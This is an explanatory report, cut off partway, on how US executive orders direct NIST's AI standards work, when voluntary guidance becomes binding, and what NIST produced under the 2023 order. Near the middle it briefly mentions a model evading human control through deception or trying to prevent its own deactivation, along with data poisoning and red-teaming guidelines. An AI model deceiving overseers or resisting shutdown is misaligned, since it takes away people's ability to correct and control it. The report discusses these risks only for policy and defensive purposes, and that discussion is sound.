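# How US executive orders on AI assign standards work to NIST, and how its voluntary guidance meets binding rules

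## Background: executive orders, NIST and what makes a rule binding

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the measurement and standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. Since 2019, US presidents have used executive orders, which are written directives to federal agencies, to assign NIST work on artificial intelligence (AI). This work includes preparing plans for technical standards and writing guidelines for evaluating, securing and red-teaming AI systems. Red-teaming is structured testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail or do harm. NIST has no power to regulate AI companies. It publishes voluntary guidance that recommends practices, and the guidance itself carries no penalty for companies that ignore it.

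Other parts of government can impose binding requirements, and they sometimes use NIST's text to do so. A federal agency can write a NIST document into a purchasing contract, and a state legislature can reward companies that follow one. The same document can therefore be voluntary for one organization and mandatory for another, depending on who has adopted it and under what law.

### What a president can order, and whom

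Presidents have issued executive orders since George Washington, although the Constitution does not mention them and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them. An order has legal effect only when the president draws on his own powers under Article II of the Constitution or on a power that Congress has delegated to him, according to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a primer for the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress. He cannot use an order to carry out policies "not otherwise authorized by law", according to an earlier Congressional Research Service report, also titled *Executive Orders*.

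In the leading case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court struck down President Harry Truman's 1952 order to seize the country's steel mills, as the National Constitution Center's *Defining the President's Constitutional Powers to Issue Executive Orders* recounts. Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion supplied the test that courts still use. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized what he does, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against Congress's will. An order for NIST to write a guideline on testing AI has a strong legal basis because Congress had already authorized NIST to do such work. An order requiring private companies to test their models would need authority from a statute. In 2023, President Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require AI developers to report on large training runs.

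Executive orders are powerful within the executive branch. Richards describes some as starting "bottom up", when an agency wants the whole branch to adopt a policy but cannot bind other agencies by itself. NIST is in that position with nearly everything it writes. However, an order may not cover every agency. In the opening of his 2023 order, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* chapter, Biden defined "agency" to exclude independent regulatory agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission.

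*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the executive order numbered 14409 that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, contains both mandatory and voluntary wording. Under section 3, government officials "shall" develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and "shall" design a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to the most capable ones, but AI developers "would be able to" take part. Section 3(c) rules out reading any of this as authority for a mandatory license or permit.

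Section 5 of the order consists of clauses that close most modern executive orders. (The January 2025 order on AI, which the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* reprints, has the same opening clause in its own final section.) Lawyers tend to skip them as boilerplate, but they are a fair summary of what an order is:

- Nothing in the order impairs "the authority granted by law" to an agency or its head. If Congress gave a decision to a particular official, the order does not take it away.
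- Agencies must carry out the order "consistent with applicable law and subject to the availability of appropriations". A deadline in an order does not override a statute, and it comes with no money.
- The order does not create any right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the United States.

*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a July explainer from the Congressional Research Service, notes that the order relies on existing appropriations. It says it is unclear who would pay for the new clearinghouse on software vulnerabilities, since the Treasury, which leads that task, had not specifically asked for funds for it in its 2027 budget.

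The clause on rights determines who can go to court. If agencies kept a developer's model for sixty days when the order provides for up to thirty, the developer could not sue under the order. Neither could a member of the public who wanted the classified benchmark finished on time. Each would have to sue under another law, and there often is one. Richards explains that the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute on how agencies make decisions, does not cover the president's own actions. Plaintiffs can still use it against an agency that implements an order, and a court can set aside the agency's action if it conflicts with a statute.

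A later president can also revoke an order simply by issuing another, so it matters which of NIST's AI duties come from presidents and which come from Congress.

### What Congress told NIST to do

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and gave it its present name in 1988. Section 272 of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* sets out its powers and describes it as a "science, engineering, technology, and measurement laboratory". The long list of functions there uses verbs such as assist, develop, cooperate, advise and coordinate. NIST keeps the national standards of measurement, sells reference materials and studies building fires. Nothing in the list allows it to issue rules for companies, license their products or fine them.

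In one area, Congress went further and wrote NIST's lack of regulatory power into law. When NIST develops voluntary cybersecurity practices for critical infrastructure, it "shall not prescribe or otherwise require" specific solutions or products. Federal, state, tribal and local agencies also may not use information that companies share with NIST for that purpose to regulate those companies. This lets companies talk openly to NIST's engineers, who are not inspectors and do not work for any.

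No other agency has general authority over AI either. As of June 2025, Congress had enacted no law establishing broad powers to regulate the development or use of AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A year later, the service's explainer on Executive Order 14409 still listed mandatory testing before release as something Congress might consider.

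Section 278h-1 of the U.S. Code covers NIST's AI duties. Congress created it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021, and added to it in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The section sets out what NIST "shall" do and what it "may" do, and defines none of this work as regulation.

The word "shall" requires NIST to advance frameworks, standards and guidelines for AI, and to support standards for trustworthy systems and for testing them for bias. NIST must also take part in the bodies that write AI standards. It had two years to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which it must update periodically.

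Where the statute says "may", the Director of NIST can support research and best practices on a longer list of subjects, including the ability of AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks, and auditing mechanisms and benchmarks for accuracy and safety. The 2022 Act added testbeds, which are environments where researchers look for the conditions that make a system fail. NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions* says the 2022 Act "directs" NIST to establish testbeds, but the Code says only that the Director "may establish" them.

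Under the statute, the Director "may" do most of the evaluation, red-teaming and security work that presidents later assigned to NIST, but doesn't have to. An executive order makes that choice for the Director by naming a document and setting a deadline. If a later president revokes the order, the work is still permitted but becomes optional again. Duties worded with "shall" remain mandatory until Congress changes them.

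Funding only loosely follows the division between statutory and presidential duties. Congress authorized $64 million for the AI section in fiscal year 2021, rising each year to $93.7 million in 2025, and listed no amounts for later years. An authorization only permits Congress to appropriate money, so NIST has to get the actual funds in each year's budget for both kinds of duties.

### The AI Risk Management Framework

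The best-known product of the statutory duty is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). The Fashion Law's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker* dates NIST's release of version 1.0 to January 26, 2023, a few weeks after the two-year mark. Congress had already specified that the framework must be voluntary, incorporate consensus standards and industry practice, align with international standards where appropriate, and not require any specific product.

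NIST's AI Risk Management Framework divides the management of risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose a bank wants to use a model to screen loan applications. Governing means deciding who in the bank is responsible for the model and what policies apply. Mapping means working out where the bank will use the model, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Measuring means testing for those problems, for example by comparing error rates across groups of applicants. Managing means acting on the results by fixing the model, restricting its use or dropping it. The framework does not set a level of acceptable risk, so a bank can follow every step and still accept a risk that another bank would refuse.

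The framework also does not bind the government by its own force. In May 2026 Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *To require Federal agencies to use the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2026), whose title implies that the existing statute does not already require this. The framework has outlasted changes of president and terminology. NIST's AI topic page, which dates from 2017 and is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), still listed the framework after an update on September 30, 2026.

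### Why private standards come first

Other bodies also write AI standards, and by law the government is supposed to turn to them before NIST. Many of American industry's technical rules come from consensus standards, which bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the engineers' association IEEE write through open participation and agreement. In section 12(d) of the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, Congress told all federal agencies to use such standards to carry out their policies. An agency can depart from this where a consensus standard would be "inconsistent with applicable law or otherwise impractical", but its head must then explain why to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and rules.

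The working instructions are in the Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016). To count as a consensus body under the circular, an organization needs five attributes:

- openness to interested parties
- a balance of interests, with none dominating
- due process, including enough time to review drafts and object
- an appeals process
- consensus, which means general agreement and need not be unanimous

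The opposite case in the circular is the "government-unique" standard, which the government develops for its own use and private firms generally use only if they have to. OMB wants agencies to rely on these as little as possible, because using outside standards saves the government the cost of writing its own and draws on private expertise. Trade law also matters, because a domestic standard can become an obstacle to imports.

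A document like the AI RMF does not fit neatly into either category. NIST wrote it with outside participation but published it under its own name, so it did not come from a consensus body. It is not very "government-unique" either, because Congress meant private companies to use it. Under the circular, agencies may use other standards when no consensus standard exists or when the existing one would work less well, and they should consider how much technology has changed since a standard's last revision. For AI, this exception could easily become the norm, because committees agree slowly and models change fast.

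OMB also expects agencies to give less scrutiny to standards that specify methods of measurement and are mainly empirical than to those that embody less objective factors. In AI testing, a procedure for counting how often a model helps with a cyberattack might qualify for less scrutiny, but a judgment about how much help is too much would not.

### From standard to guidance to rule

Under the circular, "use" of a standard includes incorporating it by reference. An agency cites the document in a regulation or contract, and the text becomes part of the requirement without being reprinted. This is the basic way voluntary text becomes compulsory, and it works for NIST guidance as well as ISO standards.

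A consensus standard such as ISO 42001, on the management of AI, has the least force, since a company can choose whether to buy and follow it. NIST guidance ranks higher only in that the government issues it. Either kind of document gains force when a government attaches a consequence to it. OMB can instruct agencies to follow it, a contracting officer can make it a term of sale, or a legislature can offer a safe harbor, which protects those who follow it from some or all liability. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?*, published by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, describes how state legislatures increasingly point companies to the AI RMF and ISO 42001 in this way. A binding federal regulation, which lawyers call a legislative rule, has the most force.

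An agency needs authority from Congress to issue a legislative rule, and the process takes time. The agency normally publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, takes public comments and publishes the final rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. Courts can then review the rule. Guidance can skip all of this, which saves agencies time and resources but reduces public involvement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021).

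An agency with regulatory power may be tempted to publish a document labeled "guidance," make clear that it will act on it, and so get the effect of a rule without going through the rulemaking process. Courts have tried for decades to define when guidance amounts to a rule, and many of the cases have been heard by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

The classic statement is in the D.C. Circuit's *Appalachian Power Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000). Under the Clean Air Act, factories and power plants need operating permits, which states issue and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can veto. A 1992 regulation required "periodic monitoring" of emissions. In 1998, without formal rulemaking, two EPA officials signed a 19-page guidance document that the power companies said greatly expanded the meaning of that phrase. The EPA argued that the companies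 could not challenge the document because it was not binding.

The court considered how the agency used the document rather than how it was labelled. It asked whether the agency treats the document as controlling in the field and in the same way as a legislative rule, whether it bases enforcement on it, and whether it leads companies or state officials to believe that permits will be invalid unless they comply. A document used this way is "for all practical purposes 'binding'". The EPA had conceded that its position on the main legal question was settled, and its field officials had to apply it. The court reviewed the document despite its boilerplate about being non-binding.

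Two years later, in *General Electric Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2002), the same court, the D.C. Circuit, found from wording alone that EPA guidance was a legislative rule, without needing to consider conduct. The guidance concerned the risks of PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, and its text was written as legally binding on both the EPA and anyone who applied to it.

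The government also won one of these cases, *National Mining Association v. McCarthy* (D.C. Circuit, 2014), which concerned EPA guidance telling staff to recommend limits on mining projects in water permits. The court refused to review the guidance. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, the court reasoned that the document did not require mining companies to do anything, state permit offices could ignore it, and the EPA could not base an enforcement action on it. The EPA had also disclaimed any binding effect throughout.

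These decisions do not establish a single test. Some courts focus on formal legal consequences and others on practical effects, according to a Congressional Research Service overview of agency policy statements. The D.C. Circuit (2019) sympathized with the wish for a single test but largely gave up on finding one, and told courts to start from the particular statutes and regulations that govern each agency action.

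That starting point nearly settles the question for NIST. The tests depend on whether an agency can refuse a permit or bring an enforcement case, and NIST can do neither to an AI company. Its AI documents hardly even count as "guidance" as these cases use the word, meaning an agency's reading of the laws it administers or its plans for using its discretion. NIST administers no regulatory law on AI. A company that felt coerced by the AI RMF would do better to identify the body coercing it, such as an agency that refused its bid or a state attorney general. Any legal challenge would be to that body's action.

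### The orders that gave NIST AI work, or changed it

Six executive orders issued between 2019 and 2026 matter most for this report, though not all of them assign NIST a task. The December 2025 order, for instance, is about overriding state AI laws, and NIST left it off its list of mandates when it updated the page in March 2026. This report includes the order because it may affect some of the state laws that refer to NIST guidance. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI*, a law firm's client alert, treats the June 2026 order as building on the December one. NIST's list does include the July 2025 AI Action Plan, which recommends many tasks for the agency, but the plan is a policy document, not an executive order.

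| Date | Order | What it meant for NIST |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence | NIST had to write a plan for federal engagement in AI standards. |
| December 2020 | Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government | The order set principles for agencies' use of AI, which NIST later reflected in the AI RMF. |
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | NIST had to produce guidelines and reports on generative AI, secure software, synthetic content and global standards; Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. |
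| January 2025 | Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence | Agencies had to review what they had done under the 2023 order and deal with anything that conflicted with the new policy. |
| December 2025 | Order on federal preemption of state AI laws | The order concerns state laws, some of which point to NIST guidance. |
| June 2026 | Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security | Other agencies lead and consult NIST, through the Secretary of Commerce; NIST has no document of its own to write. |

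## What the 2023 order told NIST to produce, and what it produced

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. NIST's status page for the order, *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, lists nine tasks, most of them due within 270 days. Seven come from section 4.1 on safety guidelines, section 4.5 on AI-generated content and section 11 on American leadership abroad. The other two concern a privacy technique called differential privacy and the screening of orders for synthetic genetic material.

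### Section 4.1: guidelines, red-teaming and places to test

Section 4.1(a) of the Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) made the Secretary of Commerce, "acting through the Director of" NIST, formally responsible for work that NIST would do. The Secretary had 270 days and had to coordinate with the Secretaries of Energy and Homeland Security and any other agency heads she thought relevant. The order did not name any company, university or advocacy group that she had to consult, though section 2 told all agencies to take outside views into account "as feasible".

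Under 4.1(a)(i), NIST had to "establish guidelines and best practices" for safe, secure and trustworthy AI, with the aim of promoting consensus industry standards. Biden specified three parts of that work:

- "developing a companion resource" to the AI RMF for generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, audio or video
- "developing a companion resource" to the Secure Software Development Framework, NIST's general guide to writing software with fewer security holes, to cover generative AI and dual-use foundation models (the order's term for broadly capable models that could pose serious risks to security or public safety)
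- "launching an initiative" on how to evaluate and audit what AI systems can do, which would produce guidance and benchmarks and concentrate on harmful abilities, for example in cybersecurity and biosecurity

The order required NIST to produce a companion resource, a document whose existence anyone can check. For benchmarks, NIST only had to start an initiative, so it could meet the deadline without having produced any.

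Section 4.1(a)(ii) required NIST to "establish appropriate guidelines" that would enable developers to red-team their models, except where AI is part of a national security system. This work included guidelines on assessing and managing dual-use foundation models and, with the Secretary of Energy and the Director of the National Science Foundation, "developing and helping to ensure the availability of testing environments". Section 4.2 tied a reporting duty for companies to the red-teaming guidelines, so they were meant to be more than advice.

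### Sections 4.5 and 11: synthetic content and global standards

Synthetic content is text, images, audio or video that algorithms have generated or significantly changed. Section 4.5(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 240 days to report on it to the Director of OMB and the president's national security adviser, after consulting whichever agencies she thought appropriate. The report had to identify existing and possible future techniques for tracing where content came from, labeling synthetic content (with watermarks, for instance) and detecting it. It also had to cover ways to stop generative AI from producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent.

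The order required three more steps after this report. Within 180 days of submitting it, the Secretary had to develop guidance on the same techniques in coordination with OMB. OMB then had another 180 days to tell agencies how to label and authenticate their own content. Finally, the council that writes federal purchasing rules had to consider amending them.

Section 11(b) required the Secretary of Commerce, in coordination with the Secretary of State, to prepare a joint effort with allies and standards bodies. She had 270 days to "establish a plan for global engagement" on AI standards. The plan could cover terminology, data handling, verification and risk management. She then had 180 days to report to the president on the resulting actions.

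Biden routed the assignments in section 4.1 through NIST's Director, but not these. *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024) lists the Department of Commerce as lead agency for the synthetic content report. The Secretary could have given the work to another part of her department, but both assignments went to NIST.

### Seven assignments and their products

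Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023. Its main deadline was 270 days later, on July 26, 2024. The synthetic content report was due within 240 days, by June 26.

| Assignment | Product | Date | Status at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI companion to the AI RMF, 4.1(a)(i)(A) | Generative AI profile, AI 600-1 | July 26, 2024 | Final |
| Companion to the Secure Software Development Framework, 4.1(a)(i)(B) | Secure-development profile, SP 800-218A | July 26, 2024 | Final |
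| Evaluation and benchmark initiative, 4.1(a)(i)(C) | NIST GenAI Challenge | Announced April 29, 2024 | Started |
| Red-teaming guidelines, 4.1(a)(ii) | Misuse-risk guideline, AI 800-1 | July 26, 2024 | Initial public draft |
| Test environments, 4.1(a)(ii)(B) | No finished environment on NIST's status page | None | Unclear |
| Synthetic content report, 4.5(a) | Report to the White House; public report, AI 100-4 | By October 30, 2024; November 20, 2024 | Both final |
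| Global standards plan, 11(b)(i) | AI 100-5 | July 26, 2024 | Final |

NIST finished both companion documents with almost no time to spare. Its Editorial Review Board approved them on July 25, the 269th day.

The benchmark initiative is harder to judge. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), whose researchers tracked the order line by line, counted the GenAI Challenge, a program for measuring generative AI, as progress on this clause. The White House later described a NIST challenge, evidently the same one, as an effort to develop methods for detecting AI-generated content. Detection is worth measuring, but it differs considerably from the cybersecurity and biosecurity capabilities that Biden had named.

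Around the start of 2024, NIST wrote that it "will" establish test environments, which would let researchers study how individual users and groups behave. It already had a testbed, Dioptra, for evaluating the security of machine-learning algorithms. The Department of Energy, which had its own assignment under section 4.1(b), expanded its testbeds and used them to test models for risks to nuclear security.

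The synthetic content work produced a report that the Department of Commerce sent to the White House and a separate NIST publication, Chandra, Dunietz and Roberts (2024), *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (AI 100-4). Baker McKenzie's *United States AI Safety Institute Releases Its First Synthetic Content Guidance Report*, a law firm's summary, describes the published report as covering existing standards, tools, methods and practices, which is nearly the wording of section 4.5(a). AI 100-4 was almost five months late if it was the public version of the report due in June, but a month early if it was the guidance required by section 4.5(b), which was due by December 23 at the latest.

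### AI 600-1: twelve risks and a list of suggested actions

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), subtitled *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, is the companion to the AI RMF. A profile applies the framework's four functions to one setting or technology. NIST identified twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

- **CBRN information or capabilities:** easier access to information or design help for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
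- **Confabulation:** false content that a model presents confidently, often called hallucination
- **Dangerous, violent or hateful content:** including encouragement of self-harm or crime
- **Data privacy:** leaks, unauthorized use or re-identification of personal data
- **Environmental impacts:** harm from the computing needed to train and run models
- **Harmful bias or homogenization:** discrimination, worse performance for some groups or languages, and outputs that are too alike
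- **Human-AI configuration:** over-reliance on a system, emotional entanglement with it, or unwarranted aversion to it
- **Information integrity:** misinformation and disinformation, including large campaigns
- **Information security:** help for hackers, and new ways to attack AI systems themselves
- **Intellectual property:** copying of protected works and exposure of trade secrets
- **Obscene, degrading or abusive content:** including synthetic child sexual abuse material and intimate images of adults without their consent
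- **Value chain and component integration:** data, models or software from third parties that nobody has properly checked

Most of the document consists of tables of suggested actions. Each action has a code that links it to the AI RMF. In GV-1.3-002, for example, "GV" stands for the govern function, "1.3" for a subcategory and "002" for the second action listed there. Govern 1.3 covers procedures for deciding how much risk management a system needs, given the organization's risk tolerance. The action is to set minimum thresholds for performance or assurance and review them as part of a "go/no-go" decision on deployment. NIST links it to three of the risks: CBRN information, confabulation, and dangerous content.

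Suppose a company is building a tool to summarize patient records. NIST warns that a false summary could lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. Following GV-1.3-002, the company would decide before testing how many invented facts per thousand summaries it will accept, and hold back the product if it finds more. NIST does not set this limit, so the company could choose a lax one and still follow the action.

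NIST also suggests more demanding actions under the same subcategory. One is for developers to write a test plan before developing highly capable models, so that they can check periodically for misuse involving CBRN weapons or cyberattacks. Another is to have a plan for halting development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk.

NIST limited the profile to risks with existing evidence and left out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. As a result, the profile's twelve risks include only two of the three examples of dangerous capability in the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. They include helping non-experts with CBRN weapons and enabling powerful cyberattacks, but not evading human control through deception. NIST's footnote on the term quotes the definition but stops before the examples. One suggested action is to establish protocols to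 ensure that people can deactivate a system when necessary, but the profile does not mention testing whether a model would try to prevent deactivation.

### SP 800-218A: how to protect a model's weights

The second companion document, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), adds AI-specific advice to the tasks in the Secure Software Development Framework. It gives each task a high, medium or low priority and separates recommendations, which an organization "should do", from considerations, which it should think about doing. Much of this advice is more concrete than that in AI 600-1.

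Task PS.1.3, which is new in this profile and has high priority, is to protect model weights from unauthorized access and modification. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Someone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission, and someone who changes them can alter its behavior. Booth and colleagues make four recommendations:

1. Keep the weights separate from the data used to train and test the model.
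2. Monitor the weights continuously for tampering and, if the model is closed, for leaks.
3. Give people and services only the access they need during development, a rule known as least privilege.
4. Add further protections in proportion to the risk. Examples are encryption, cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints that reveal any change to a file), approval by more than one person, and air-gapped environments, which have no outside network connection.

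A neighboring task on storage suggests considering a stricter option, which is to prevent all human access to the weights. A large developer guarding a very capable model might do that, while a small company adapting an open model could reasonably decide against it. Both would be using the profile as intended, since it describes itself as a starting point and tells organizations to weigh risk, cost and feasibility.

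NIST also added a practice, PW.3, on checking data before use. Under PW.3, developers should look for signs of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in the training data to change how the model behaves. They should also record where the data came from and note which data have no known origin.

The profile covers cybersecurity during the development of a model, including building it into other software. It does not cover deploying and operating the finished system, so a developer that followed every task would still need other guidance for those stages. Booth and colleagues suggest that a buyer and a developer sign an agreement on who carries out each task and how each party will attest that it has done so. The buyer could use such an agreement to make the advice binding on the developer.

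### What the deadline gained and what it cost

Under the underlying statute, NIST's Director "may" do most of this work but doesn't have to. The 2023 order made it mandatory and set a deadline, so the public could check whether NIST delivered on time. NIST completed two substantial companion documents and an international plan in nine months while working on several other tasks, whereas the AI RMF had taken just over two years.

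NIST could build the companions on earlier frameworks, so its staff could collect known practices, sort them under existing headings and ask outside experts what was missing. The AI RMF was less than a year old when Biden signed the order, and Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* dates the software framework to February 2022.

Benchmarks and test environments are harder to produce quickly, because someone first has to work out how to measure what is being tested. In AI 600-1, NIST referred to the "generally immature state of the science of AI measurement and safety". Booth and colleagues described AI development as "still much more of an art than an exact science". An agency can meet a deadline by publishing its best current advice, but meeting a deadline does not make a test valid. The assignments that depended most on measurement had produced the least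 by the end of 2024.

Even the finished documents have gaps. AI 600-1 covers only some of the AI RMF's subcategories, because NIST's public working group had concentrated on governance, tracing the origin of content, testing before deployment and disclosure of incidents. SP 800-218A tells developers what to do but gives no AI-specific examples of how to do it, though NIST was considering adding them in a later version. With a longer deadline, NIST might have filled some of these gaps, but the field would have changed in the meantime. On biological weapons, AI 600-1 cites studies in which language models gave minimal help beyond what a search engine provides, and it limits that finding to the models available at the time.

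On balance, the deadline worked well for the companion documents. For evaluation, setting a date for a first method and later dates for revising it would have suited the state of the science better than ordering NIST to launch an initiative. Biden used that approach in section 4.5(b), where he required "periodic" updates to the synthetic content guidance.

### Staff and money

Like other executive orders, this one came with no money, so NIST had to fund the nine tasks from its existing budget. Congress had authorized money for NIST's AI work, rising to $93.7 million for fiscal year 2025, but an authorization does not guarantee funding. The White House summary of the order's first year mentions $68 million for AI research at the Department of Energy and $23 million for a privacy program at the National Science Foundation, but gives no figure for NIST's guidelines.

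A small core of people appears to have written most of the text in the published documents. AI 600-1 credits eight NIST staff members and guest researchers by name. SP 800-218A has six authors, of whom four worked at NIST, one at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and one at a private firm. AI 100-4 has three authors. Three people appear on two of the documents, so the total is fourteen. This count leaves out the many others who contributed through comments, workshops and the working group.

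For the task on synthetic genetic material, NIST signed a two-year agreement in February 2024 with a nonprofit, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium. The Department of Commerce set up a new center within NIST, the US AI Safety Institute, to take on testing and red-teaming guidelines. The government renamed it CAISI in June 2025 and CAISSI in autumn 2026; this report calls it CAISI throughout. Across the government, the White House counted more than 250 new AI practitioners in the order's first year, including more than 30 who joined a new AI corps at the Department of Homeland Security.

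### Was everything done on schedule?

On October 30, 2024, the White House announced that agencies had "completed on schedule each action" due in the order's first year, more than 100 in all. The best-known independent check, Stanford's tracker, divides the order into 150 requirements. According to Stanford HAI's *Tracking the U.S. AI Executive Order*, the researchers marked a requirement as implemented only if they found sufficient public evidence apart from White House fact sheets.

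| Checkpoint | Requirements the White House said were complete | Confirmed by Stanford HAI |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 21 | 11 (52%) |
| 180 days | 69 | 49 (71%) |

The 90-day figures come from Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*. At 180 days, the researchers could not confirm 20 requirements. They rated 11 of these as in progress and found no conclusive evidence on the other nine. Outsiders therefore had to take almost three in ten of the White House's claims on trust. The claims may still have been right, and agencies may have had good reasons, such as national security, to keep some work private.

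The tracker does not show whether NIST met its main deadline of July 26, 2024, because Stanford HAI last updated the implementation status on June 18. At that time, the tracker rated the section 4.1 assignments and the synthetic content report as in progress.

NIST's publication record partly supports the White House's claim. Both companion documents and the global standards plan were final on the day they were due. The misuse-risk guideline was only an initial public draft, though the White House included "frameworks" for dual-use foundation models among the year's publications. The White House also credited the Department of Commerce with developing guidelines on differential privacy, which NIST's status page still listed as a draft after November 20. These actions were complete only if publishing a draft counts as establishing a guideline.

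Some steps were not yet due when Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The report to the president on the global standards plan was due two days later, counting 180 days from July 26. OMB's instructions to agencies on labeling their own content could have come as late as June 2025.

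## How NIST asked for public comment, and how one testing guideline changed

Before finishing its main guidance under the 2023 order, NIST issued a general request for evidence and then published drafts for public comment. AI 800-1, a guideline on the misuse of AI models, went through two rounds of comment. Comparing its drafts shows which objections NIST acted on.

| Consultation | Published | Comments due | Time to reply | What followed |
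|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | December 21, 2023 | February 2, 2024 | 43 days | Drafts in spring 2024 |
| Four draft documents | May 7, 2024 | June 2, 2024 | 26 days | Three final documents in July, one in November |
| AI 800-1, first draft | July 26, 2024 | September 9, 2024 | 45 days | Second draft |
| AI 800-1, second draft | January 15, 2025 | March 15, 2025 | 59 days | No known final version |

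### The December 2023 request

NIST began with a request for information (RFI), a public notice in which an agency asks for views and evidence without proposing a rule (NIST, 2023). Anyone could reply, in up to 25 pages. NIST planned to make all submissions public and refused any submitted with a request for confidentiality, so developers could not use the process to tell NIST about test results or security weaknesses they wanted to keep private.

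The questions covered three of the order's subjects in most detail:

- **Red-teaming:** Where does it help most, and what can it not find? How much access to a model do testers need? Who should be on a red team, and can small organizations afford one?
- **Evaluation:** What metrics, benchmarks and test environments exist, and what is missing? NIST wanted ways to measure whether a model makes CBRN risks worse, helps hackers or introduces bias. It also asked about comparing AI systems with existing practice, for example in randomized trials with human subjects.
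- **Synthetic content:** How well do watermarking, labeling and detection work? Do labels survive when someone edits the content, and can malicious users get around them? What changes when anyone can download the model?

Some of NIST's questions were very basic, such as whether the "unit of analysis" for red-teaming should be the model, the system around it or a particular deployment. The answer matters because a model that refuses a dangerous request in a company's own chatbot may comply when someone runs it without the chatbot's filters.

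### What respondents wanted

NIST's published list of submissions has 242 entries. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI replied, as did National Nurses United, Greenpeace USA and a group of twenty states. About a third of the entries are from named individuals or anonymous senders. The order also told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency, to consult on models whose weights anyone can download. That narrower subject drew more than 300 comments, according to NTIA (2024).

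Two think tanks wanted NIST to concentrate on the most capable models. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) argued in its *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* that outside testers need enough access, independence, expertise and resources to examine a model properly. IAPS also asked NIST to distinguish between types of red-teaming, because practitioners use the word for many techniques.

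The other think tank was the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford. Its *Response to the RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the Executive Order* dealt only with dual-use foundation models. GovAI's researchers wanted developers to publish safety policies and decide in advance which test results would show an unacceptable risk. They also wanted developers to estimate risks before major decisions such as releasing a model, accept outside scrutiny and report safety incidents to the authorities.

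Others worried about relying too heavily on tests. The Hacking Policy Council, a group of industry experts on security research, said testing should be only one part of a program that also includes risk assessment, vulnerability management and incident response plans. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, devoted two of its six topics to errors and incidents, including how to define them.

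Data & Society's *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024) raised a more fundamental objection. Citing a letter from the House science committee, the research institute said that AI safety methods are contested and "lack scientific validity". It saw NIST's task as building agreement on sound methods. IAPS's proposal to write guidelines around desired outcomes rather than specific techniques would partly address this problem, because developers could replace a weak test without waiting for NIST to revise its text. However, judging whether a developer has achieved the outcome would still require a valid test.

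Business groups were comfortable with NIST's existing approach. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, began its comment, *Request for Information (RFI) Related to NIST's Assignments* (2024), by praising the AI RMF.

NIST used the replies to draft the generative AI profile, the synthetic content report and the global standards plan. It drew on an online workshop held in January for a fourth document, on secure software. NIST then gave the public 26 days to comment on all four drafts (NIST, 2024). It published final versions of three of them on July 26, less than eight weeks after comments closed.

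### AI 800-1: the July 2024 draft

NIST published the first draft of AI 800-1, written by CAISI, on the same day. NIST presented it as part of its response to the order's assignments on red-teaming and evaluation.

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) concerns people who deliberately use a model to do harm, for example by developing a biological weapon, attacking computer networks or generating child sexual abuse material. It leaves out accidents, bias and hallucination. The main audience is the company that first develops a model. The draft has seven objectives and 21 practices for meeting them:

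1. **Anticipate misuse.** Before building a model, list the people who might misuse it, what they would do with it and how much harm would follow. Estimate what the model will be able to do by comparing it with existing ones.
2. **Plan.** Decide what level of risk is unacceptable for each of these threats, and how to stay below it.
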